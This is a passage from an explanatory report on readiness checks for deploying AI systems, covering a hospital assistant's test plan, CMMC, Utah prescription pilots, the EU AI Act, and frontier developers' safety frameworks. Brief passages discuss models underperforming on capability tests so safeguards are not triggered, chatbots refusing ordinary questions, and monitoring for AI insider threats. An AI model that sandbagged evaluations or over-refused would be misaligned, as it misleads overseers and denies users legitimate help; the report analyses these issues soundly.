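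An extension is fine if the plan allows for it in advance and compensates with a stricter passing rule. For example, the hospital could plan to test 350 drafts and answer yes if there are no errors. If there is exactly one, it tests another 170 and answers yes if they are all correct. Any other result is a failure. An assistant with a 1 percent error rate has a 3.0 percent chance of passing at the first stage and a 1.9 percent chance of passing at the second, for a total still below 5 percent. A good assistant with a 0.2 percent error rate passes about 74 percent of the time, nearly as often as in a fixed test of 473 drafts, and about half the time the hospital can stop after 350.

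Retests after a failure need a similar allowance. If the hospital wants to allow up to two attempts and keep the total risk at 5 percent, it can give each attempt half the risk, which raises the number of clean drafts each attempt needs from 299 to 368. The allowance matters most when little has changed between attempts. After a thorough repair, the second test is closer to a test of a new system.

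The hospital may also run out of fresh messages. It could ask a language model to write some, but Tam warns that synthetic data can fail to reproduce rare groups and the oddities of real records. An invented sample may lack messages such as "the little white ones, two or was it three".

The hospital chooses the fixed test of 473 drafts and finds one error, which is just enough for a yes.

### Closing the remaining items

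Changing the instructions created a new version of the assistant, so C1's yes expired and the four-language tests for C3 were out of date. The hospital should therefore make all its changes first, freeze the version and then run every test on it. Otherwise, each repair can invalidate a completed test.

For C1, the hospital can reuse its 400 emergency messages because nobody has adjusted the assistant in response to them. The assistant again misses none. The staff repeat the trial week for C4, and the counts match.

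In the first rehearsal for C5, the night shift follows the procedure and calls a phone number that nobody answers. The item stays partial even though the rehearsal has taken place, because the hospital wanted a fallback that works in practice. The ward corrects the number, rehearses again and gets through the shift. C6 takes one afternoon, plus two days of waiting for a translation.

The hospital then launches in four languages. Every item is yes under those operating conditions, and the C3 row stays open for the wider service. Ten weeks later, the assistant meets the test minimums in the last two languages and starts to handle all six.

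### When the model changes

Three months later, the supplier replaces the model. To decide which items to reopen, the hospital asks whether the evidence for each answer depended on the part that changed:

| Item | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1: emergencies | Reopens | The new model may judge urgency differently |
| C2: doses | Reopens | The new model may follow the dose instructions less reliably |
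| C3: languages | Reopens for all six | Better English doesn't imply better Polish |
| C4: logs | Needs a short check | The model doesn't write the log, but its connection to the log may have changed |
| C5: fallback | Stays closed | The procedure is for when the assistant is off |
| C6: notice | Stays closed | Software still drafts the replies |

If the supplier allows it, the hospital can keep using the old model until the new one passes. If not, the interim restrictions return, and nurses write the replies that the new model isn't yet approved to draft.

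The specification for C1 has a flaw. Its approval expires after any change to the version, which includes the medicines database. If the database changes weekly, the hospital would have to repeat 400 emergency tests every week, and staff would soon ignore the rule. It would be better to state in advance which changes need a full retest and which need only a short one, say 50 dose questions after a routine database update. Fifty drafts without errors can't show that the system still meets the 1 percent limit, but a test of that size would probably expose a badly broken database.

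### Plans of action in US information security

"Plan of action and milestones" is a long-standing term in US information security for a corrective action plan. Some of the most exact rules about working under one come from the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US Department of War uses to check that its contractors protect sensitive information. At Level 2, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements, according to the department's *About CMMC*.

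The rule is in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each unmet requirement, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The total can be negative. To get "conditional" status with some requirements unmet, the contractor needs at least 88 points, 80 percent of the maximum. It may defer only one-point requirements, with an exception for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. Six requirements can never be deferred, including escorting visitors and keeping logs of physical access.

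These rules combine the score and the gates from the previous section. A contractor that misses 22 deferrable one-point requirements has 88 points and qualifies. One that misses a single five-point requirement has 105 points and doesn't. Five of the six barred requirements are worth only one point each, so a contractor could have deferred them if the rule had relied on points alone. (The sixth is the security plan that describes the system, without which nobody can complete the assessment.)

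CMMC assessors mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and only two requirements can earn partial credit. One is multi-factor authentication, where a contractor that covers only remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five. Any other half-finished requirement is "not met", even if the contractor has a plan to finish it, because a plan is "not a substitute for a completed requirement". Draft policies don't count as evidence either.

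The contractor has 180 days to close the plan, and an assessment must confirm the closure. If the contractor misses the deadline, its conditional status expires. The department can award contracts on conditional status, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), so losing it has commercial consequences. The closing assessment covers only the requirements that were unmet, so if a repair broke something else, the damage could go undetected. The hospital would have made the same mistake if it had retested C2 but not C1. CMMC partly makes up for this by requiring a senior official to affirm, after the closing assessment and every year, that the contractor still complies. Under *Subpart 204.75* of the defence procurement rules, a status also depends on compliance not having changed since the assessment.

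One less strict provision counts a temporary deficiency as met if the contractor has an operational plan that reviews it and shows progress. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a guide for contractors, points out that an operational plan doesn't need a timeline. Such a deficiency could therefore stay open for a long time.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the programme's next phase, which was due to start on November 10. For now it can require only self-assessments, alongside selected government checks. The 180-day limit still applies, but a contractor that assesses itself also confirms that it has met the outstanding requirements. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses, over half of them in favour of the pause. Critics had objected to the cost for small businesses. The department's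 chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to focus less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### Deploying while answers are partial

Waiting for every yes leaves patients without a useful service, and some evidence only comes from real use. For example, the hospital can't learn from old messages whether nurses become less careful after a month of good drafts. The usual compromise is staged release, in which the organisation starts with tight supervision and relaxes it as evidence accumulates.

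Utah began such a pilot in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose app diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels for it. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app handed to a person. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the app needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

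The figures are modest statistical evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 90 percent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and if none of 500 does, it could be as high as 0.6 percent. This evidence may be enough for acne creams, but far too little for a drug that can stop someone's heart. The minimum number of weeks matters too, because side effects take time to appear.

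A 95 percent target for agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. The State of Utah made this more informative comparison for another pilot, reporting that in early data reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

Supervision also catches fewer problems as it loosens. Suppose the app writes 300 prescriptions a month and 1 percent are wrong. A physician who reads all 300 has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad prescription, while one who reads a sample of 30 has a 26 percent chance. Once physicians read only a sample, the pilot depends heavily on patients reporting side effects.

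Utah also has rules for halting or reversing a system's progress. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a missed benchmark stops the advance. A severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure returns the system to full physician review, and the company must report the incident within 24 hours. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the proposal that contains the safety protocol, so the company can't change its targets on its own.

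The state has changed the criteria for an earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before it could ask to move beyond full review. It now needs 250 within each group of medicines, and each group advances separately. Under the old rule, a group that made up 4 percent of prescriptions might have advanced after ten cases. The state also removed two drugs from the list. Regulators made these changes after the pilot began, but the changes raised the standard and narrowed the operating conditions, and the office publishes them.

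In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic's pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot and, as the law firm Hooper Lundy reports, pointed out that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals aren't low risk, because someone has to notice overdue blood tests, new side effects and interactions with other drugs. Full physician review addresses that objection only while the review continues. If Public Citizen is right, a high rate of agreement on routine renewals would be weak evidence about the patients who most need attention.

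### When partial becomes permanent

A temporary restriction is easy to forget once a system is running and people depend on it. Utah limits a pilot to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions, so a system could spend three years in the first stage. That isn't especially dangerous, since two physicians would still approve every acne prescription. It is more dangerous if someone lifts the restriction while the gap remains. In a busy week, someone at the hospital might let the assistant draft doses again "just until Monday", and nobody might remember to change it back.

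The most useful of the few simple measures that can reveal this is the age of the open items. Organisations often report the average time they took to close an item instead, which leaves out everything they haven't closed. If eight items took 20 days each and two have been open for 300 days, the average time to close is still 20 days. The age should run from the date of the original answer, because otherwise a team can reset it by closing a row and opening a new one for the same gap.

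Missed deadlines are also worth counting, including those a manager agreed to extend. If extended deadlines don't count as missed, a plan can be years late with no missed deadlines on record.

Reopened items are harder to interpret. An item may reopen because the supplier changed the model, which shows that the process is working, or because the closing evidence was poor, which suggests that somebody closed it too readily. The hospital should count the two separately. It should also be suspicious if no items have reopened after a year of updates, since the most likely explanation is that nobody checked them.

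These figures help only if something happens when they get worse. Under CMMC, the approval expires, which gives contractors a strong reason to finish but may be too abrupt for a hospital whose patients rely on the service. Returning to closer supervision, as in Utah, is gentler and still takes enough staff time to be noticeable. If the deadline for C3 had been postponed three times, the four-language service would in effect have become permanent. The hospital should then openly approve it as a permanent four-language service and tell patients who write in the other two languages that a nurse will keep answering them.

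## Which official checklists apply before an AI system is used?

The hospital chose its own conditions and minimums. Governments and industry groups also publish lists, and some organisations have to complete one before they may use an AI system. The main ones compare as follows:

| Instrument | Who completes it | Form of the answers | What follows a no | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The system's provider, once the rules apply | Documents and test results for each requirement | The provider may not sell the system or put it into use | Before release for some systems, afterwards for any |
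| ALTAI (EU, 2020) | Anyone who wants to | Yes/no and open questions | Nothing | None |
| China's security requirements for generative AI | Companies offering a service to the public | Pass and refusal rates on test questions | The company has to fix the service before it can register | The regulator, at registration |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Multiple choice, converted to points | More points for risk can mean more safeguards | Expert review at higher impact levels |
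| Singapore's AI Verify | Anyone who wants to | Yes/no process checks and technical tests | The report records it | Optional |
| Coalition for Health AI's checklists | Anyone who wants to | Yes/no | The checklist records it | Optional |

In the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A hospital that builds an assistant around a model it bought can be both.

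### From a voluntary list to a law

The European Commission's expert group on AI published the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) in 2020. Its questions fall under seven headings: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability. Developers answer them for their own benefit, and the list includes a disclaimer that completing it does not guarantee anything.

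The AI Act of 2024 made much of this binding for systems it classes as high-risk. Buscemi and colleagues organised the Act's duties for these systems under the same seven headings, but had to add four more for quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. All four produce records that an outsider can inspect, which matters less when a team fills in a checklist only for itself.

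A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may perform a safety function in a product that is covered by Annex I and already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Or it may have a purpose listed as sensitive in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, migration, biometric identification or deciding who gets public benefits. The council's assistant would therefore probably become high-risk if it began to decide housing claims instead of explaining the rules. The hospital's assistant is harder to classify because it tells some patients to seek urgent help, which is close to the emergency patient triage covered by Annex III.

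A provider can also treat the whole checklist as not applicable if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though the use is on the list. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database before release. Authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody has to approve them before release. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry, which no longer needs a summary of the provider's reasons. The Omnibus mainly postponed the high-risk rules, none of which applies yet.

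### What the high-risk rules require

Article 8 obliges the provider to meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15. Most of the hospital's conditions have a place there:

| Article | Subject | Hospital's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Finding, reducing and monitoring risks | The worries behind all six |
| 10 | Quality and suitability of data | C3 (languages) |
| 11 | Technical documentation | None |
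| 12 | Automatic logs | C4 (logs) |
| 13 | Information for the deployer | None |
| 14 | Human oversight | None, though a nurse approves every draft |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | C1 (emergencies), C2 (doses), C5 (fallback) |

C6, the notice to patients, is missing because Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the deployer. Duties to inform the public are in a separate part of the Act. The comparison also shows that the hospital's list has no condition on security or on whether the nurses can oversee the assistant well. A nurse who approves 200 drafts an hour would meet the operating conditions but probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14.

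Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance. The hospital followed this rule for C1 and C2. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and, like the Australian standard, leaves the number to whoever applies it. The provider must still declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, so buyers can compare it with their own minimum.

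The evidence goes into the technical documentation, and Annex IV lists what that must contain. The provider must describe the system's purpose, how it was developed, where the data came from, how people oversee it, and why the performance metrics are suitable. The provider must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and a plan for monitoring the system after release. Under the 2026 amendments, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger ones may supply this information on a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up.

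### One clause as seventeen questions

These articles are far from a usable checklist. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to write a toolkit for systems that read CVs, score the candidates and propose a shortlist, from which people make the final choice. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and added 488 guiding questions. At ten minutes each, answering all the questions would take about 81 hours.

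Article 10(2) requires the provider to manage its data in a way that suits the system's purpose. Letter (a) covers design choices, and letter (b) covers where the data came from and how the provider collected it. The system in the toolkit uses another company's model without further training, so the Act applies these rules only to the testing data. Even so, the two letters lead to 17 questions.

Ten of them belong to letter (a). These include which languages the CVs may be in and how the team checked any translation, whether the test data represents real use, how the team chose its metrics, and who labelled the data. The seven for letter (b) include whether the team has documented its sources, how it deals with copyrighted or illegal material, and whether it recorded the original purpose of any personal information.

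Most of these questions collect evidence. They start with "how", "what", "which" or "why", so nobody can answer them yes or no. Punzi and colleagues apply the all-yes rule one level up, to the 94 items, each of which gets a yes or a no with no grade in between. They have already removed the duties that don't apply to this kind of system, so the provider has to show that it satisfies every remaining item.

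It also has few thresholds. "Is the test data representative?" is a good reminder, but two assessors could easily give different answers. To make the question testable, a bank might require each language's share of the test CVs to be within five percentage points of its share of last year's applications. The bank would need a separate condition for how well the system performs in each language.

The toolkit also shows how quickly a legal checklist goes out of date. One question under letter (b) is whether the team complied with Article 10(5), on sensitive personal data. The paper appeared in November, and in July 2026 the Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. A team that follows the question will probably still do the right thing, because the safeguards are much the same. But a checklist drawn from a law needs a version and an expiry date, just as one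 drawn from a test does.

Punzi and colleagues suggest using documents and experiments as evidence. For example, to find out which features of a candidate affect the score, developers can delete an item from a CV and see whether the score changes. They can do this with any model. If the model is open, they can also examine which features it relies on. If it is closed, they depend on what the supplier tells them, and the Act entitles them to much less information than it gives regulators.

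The bank remains legally responsible for the whole system in either case. Punzi and colleagues argue that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't solve this problem, because it is voluntary and has largely the same limits on disclosure. A written agreement with the supplier might solve it. The amended Act requires one that covers the information and technical access the provider needs, and adds fines for breaking this rule. It is hard to know how much access a single bank or hospital will get from a large AI company, which can cite trade secrets.

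### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The timetable is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain uses of AI |
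| 2 August 2026 | Most rules outside the high-risk part |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid checks that an identical tool launched a month later would have to undergo, which gives providers a reason to release early. The exemption may not last long for AI products, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant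 change, but the provider makes the initial judgement about whether it does.

The standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce such standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the next deadline as August 2025, while a working paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, and both dates have passed.

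So far there is one harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first to support the Act, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning how a provider organises its work. As of late October, no harmonised standard covered data, human oversight or accuracy, so a provider couldn't yet use one to show that its system performs well enough. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 standards still in development, including one on risk management and a planned checklist for managing AI risks.

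Whoever writes these standards will in effect decide much of what counts as ready to deploy. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open.

### When the provider may assess itself

For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system. The procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (text reproduced by Springlex), meaning an organisation that a government has authorised to carry out these assessments. Self-assessment applies to the recruitment system and to systems that mark exams or decide on benefits.

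Under the procedure set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes. None of these steps includes a new test, so if the documented tests were too small or too easy, the provider that ran them has to notice.

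Biometric systems, such as face recognition, have a stricter rule. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Because the standards are missing, biometric providers could not assess themselves if the high-risk rules applied today. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

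Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards. A self-assessment covers the same two subjects, but under *Annex VII* the notified body reads the documents and can refuse a certificate.

Regulated products go through the procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. If the hospital's assistant counted both as emergency triage and as a medical device, the device procedure would take precedence. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. For a high-risk product, the manufacturer must also have followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Delays in writing these could therefore mean that more products need assessment by outside organisations,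 called notified bodies, which may be short of AI expertise. Under certain conditions, the 2026 amendments let notified bodies assess AI in the products they already cover before they are separately designated to do so, but they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The German engineering association VDE notes an exception for changes that the provider has determined and documented in advance. The hospital similarly decided in advance which updates to its medicines database needed only a short test.

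Even when a provider assesses its own system, national authorities can investigate the system after release. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that is part of very large online platforms. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order corrections and impose fines. A company that ignores an order can face further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But these powers work best when somebody has reported a problem, and by then people have usually been using the system for a while.

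The Act also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, to assess how most of the high-risk systems in Annex III could affect people's fundamental rights before first using them. The AI Office has to produce a template for the questionnaire, including an automated tool, and deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessment. The council would have to complete the rights assessment before letting AI decide housing claims, recording who might suffer harm and what it will do about it. The assessment has no pass mark, so the council still decides whether to use the system.

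### Numbers, points and reports

China's security requirements for generative AI services come closest to the hospital's specification because they include numbers. The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It specifies how large the banks of test questions must be, what share of sampled answers must be acceptable, and how often the service must refuse questions it shouldn't answer. It also limits how often the service may refuse ordinary questions. Without that limit, a chatbot that refused everything would do very well, just as an assistant that sent every patient to the emergency department would pass C1.

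A standard can set exact pass rates and still test for the wrong things. Many of the risks in the Chinese standard concern political content, so a high score is weak evidence that a chatbot gives correct doses. The pass rates also apply to the sample, with no allowance for chance. A service whose true rate is exactly at the limit has roughly an even chance of passing. The hospital's method would fail the same service about 95 percent of the time, because it requires the upper bound on the failure rate to be below the limit.

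Canada's assessment is compulsory for federal departments that automate decisions about people. The score determines only which safeguards a department needs, so no answer can stop a project. At the higher impact levels, these safeguards include review by outside experts. The department must also publish the results, so journalists and researchers can challenge answers that look too favourable.

Singapore's AI Verify is voluntary and doesn't set a pass mark for its process checks or technical tests. The sample report described earlier was complete even though most of its process checks weren't marked "Yes". Readers can learn a good deal from such a report, but only if the company chooses to share it.

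The Coalition for Health AI divides its checklists by stage of a system's life, from planning to monitoring after launch. This is useful to a hospital because some questions need to be asked before launch. For example, it is best to find out before signing a contract whether the training data included patients like the hospital's own.

### Which ones can stop a deployment

Only the AI Act and the Chinese requirements make a "no" on the checklist a legal obstacle to release. The US memorandum on high-impact AI has a similar effect within the federal government, because an agency must stop any use whose risks it can't adequately reduce. Canada's assessment changes the conditions of a deployment, and the other checklists only record answers.

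These requirements are harder to get past in some places than in others. A Chinese company has to satisfy a regulator before it can offer its service. Under the AI Act, providers will assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and their incentive to be strict is the possibility of a later investigation.

A buyer can make up for some of this by making a voluntary checklist a condition of its contract with a supplier. The hospital can ask for a completed AI Verify report or health checklist, name the items that must be answered "yes", and refuse to sign until it has seen the evidence.

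## What conditions do frontier developers set for release?

Companies that build frontier models mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready for release. Since 2023, many have published their conditions in frontier safety frameworks, under names such as "Responsible Scaling Policy" and "Preparedness Framework". These frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use other tests for everyday errors.

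Most of the conditions require a developer to have stated safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches a stated capability. Anthropic (2026), in a post about its own policy, presents this as a way to prepare for risks that don't yet exist when a company writes its rules. The developer commits itself before anyone knows which model will reach the capability, and it adds expensive safeguards only when a model needs them.

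### Two questions in one condition

Suppose a developer sets the condition "If the model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, filters must block such requests before release." An assessor has to answer two questions:

| Can the model do it? | Are the filters good enough? | May the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any answer | Yes |
| Yes or unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Yes or unknown | Partial or no | No |

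In this table, "unknown" counts as a yes, whereas the hospital would have counted it as a no. That was cautious for the hospital because a no blocked its launch. Here, a no to the first question permits the release, so a developer that counted an unknown as a no could qualify a model for release by not testing it. If the question were reworded as "Has the developer shown that the model lacks this ability?", an unknown could safely count as a no.

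Unlike the hospital, which wanted its assistant to do well in the tests, a developer may want its model to do badly so that it doesn't have to pay for safeguards. A half-hearted test is enough to produce that result. In many frameworks, developers therefore promise "elicitation", a serious attempt to find out everything the model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more attempts or extra training.

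### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies and identifies nine elements:

| Element | Companies that include it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on the released model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
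| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |

(The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.)

All twelve companies METR reviewed promise safeguards, but only eight have both capability thresholds and conditions for halting release, the two parts of a complete if-then condition. METR recorded only whether each element was present, and some companies have since weakened their halting conditions.

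It can be hard to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model meets a condition, as two examples that METR quotes show. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons applies if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying the model. Google DeepMind's threshold applies if a model gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this adds to the expected harm on a severe scale.

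OpenAI measures assistance against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as other AI models improve. But "meaningful" and "sufficiently" are open to interpretation, like "adequate detail" in AMSTAR 2, on which assessors often disagreed. To check Google DeepMind's condition, an outside assessor would need to see the scenarios it depends on.

A trial could make either condition testable. The developer could give 100 novices harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, let half of them use the model, and decide beforehand what difference in success rates would count as meaningful. But such trials are slow, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic supported an extensive one in a laboratory and found the results were still ambiguous.

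### A template for smaller developers

Companies whose models are well behind the leaders can start from METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy with blanks to fill in. It relies at first on cheap tests. The developer may treat a model as safe to develop and deploy, as far as catastrophic risks are concerned, if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below chosen limits on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
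- The model scores below chosen limits on tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
- Nobody has specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

Developers fill in the limits themselves, with published scores listed beside the blanks for comparison. For example, human experts scored 79 percent on a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols and an OpenAI model from 2024 scored 73.1 percent, so a cautious developer might set the limit at 50 percent. To be released, a model has to score below every limit.

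If any condition fails, stricter measures take effect immediately. The developer defines the capabilities it considers hazardous, sets security and safety requirements for each, and tests the model much more thoroughly. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities they can rule out. For the rest, the developer must meet the requirements or halt development and deployment until it can. It repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in methods) as the last one it tested this way.

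METR's template has most of the fields in the hospital's, including an owner, a verifier, thresholds and a date for retesting, but none for sample size or confidence level. It also adds two useful numbers for each hazardous capability. One is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the capability. The other is the score that a model with the capability would probably get. A result between the two could naturally be marked "partial".

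The reference scores are out of date. Many models that anyone can download today would exceed limits based on the best models of early 2024, so a small company that builds on one could face the stricter measures from the first day. It might then be tempted to raise the limits, which the template allows, but a committee must approve the change at least two weeks in advance and the company must publish it.

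### One threshold, several answers

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how wording can determine whether a threshold is met. The company uses its models to help build their successors, and if this made progress much faster, its safety work might not keep up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that under the current policy, the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. The company need only "observe or expect" this doubling, but automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

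On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 (the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, since a company can expect faster progress from future models even if its newest one does not meet the threshold.

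Small changes to the condition would have changed the answer:

| Wording of the condition | Answer in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model could replace the research staff | No; Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close |
| AI has doubled researchers' productivity | Probably yes; staff informally report a twelvefold gain |
| AI has already doubled the pace of progress | Disputed |
| The company observes or expects that doubling | Yes, on expectation |

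Doubling productivity is much easier than doubling progress. The policy's February wording could mean either, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates the difference. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of 2² to 3², or about four to nine. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten.

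The dispute over the observed pace is partly about a small difference in numbers. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report, Zinner writes. Probably no one can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking they hadn't. In a broader assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Cotra, who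 works at METR but didn't contribute to that assessment, reads it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Unlike a "yes" to the hospital's C1, a "yes" to this condition is bad news, since it means that the danger the policy describes has arrived or is on its way. The answer also rests on a forecast. Allowing forecasts makes sense, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them has already taken place. But nobody can check a forecast the way a safety officer can recount 400 drafts. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

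An assessor could get a more useful answer by splitting the question in two. In November, the answer to "Has the company observed the doubling?" would have been unknown, and the answer to "Does the company expect it?" would have been yes. The record for the second question should include the forecast, its probability and a date by which events could prove it wrong. A "partial" answer would need a written minimum, such as a pace 1.5 times the old one, at which some safeguards start. A factor of 1.97 would then clearly count as partial, and less would depend on whether the true figure was slightly above or below 2.

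If the answer is yes, Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats from human and AI insiders. It also plans to do more security research and to test systematically whether its models behave as intended. It doesn't promise to stop developing or releasing models.

### The end of the pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

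Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped and were putting competitiveness first. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for the highest levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told *TIME* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

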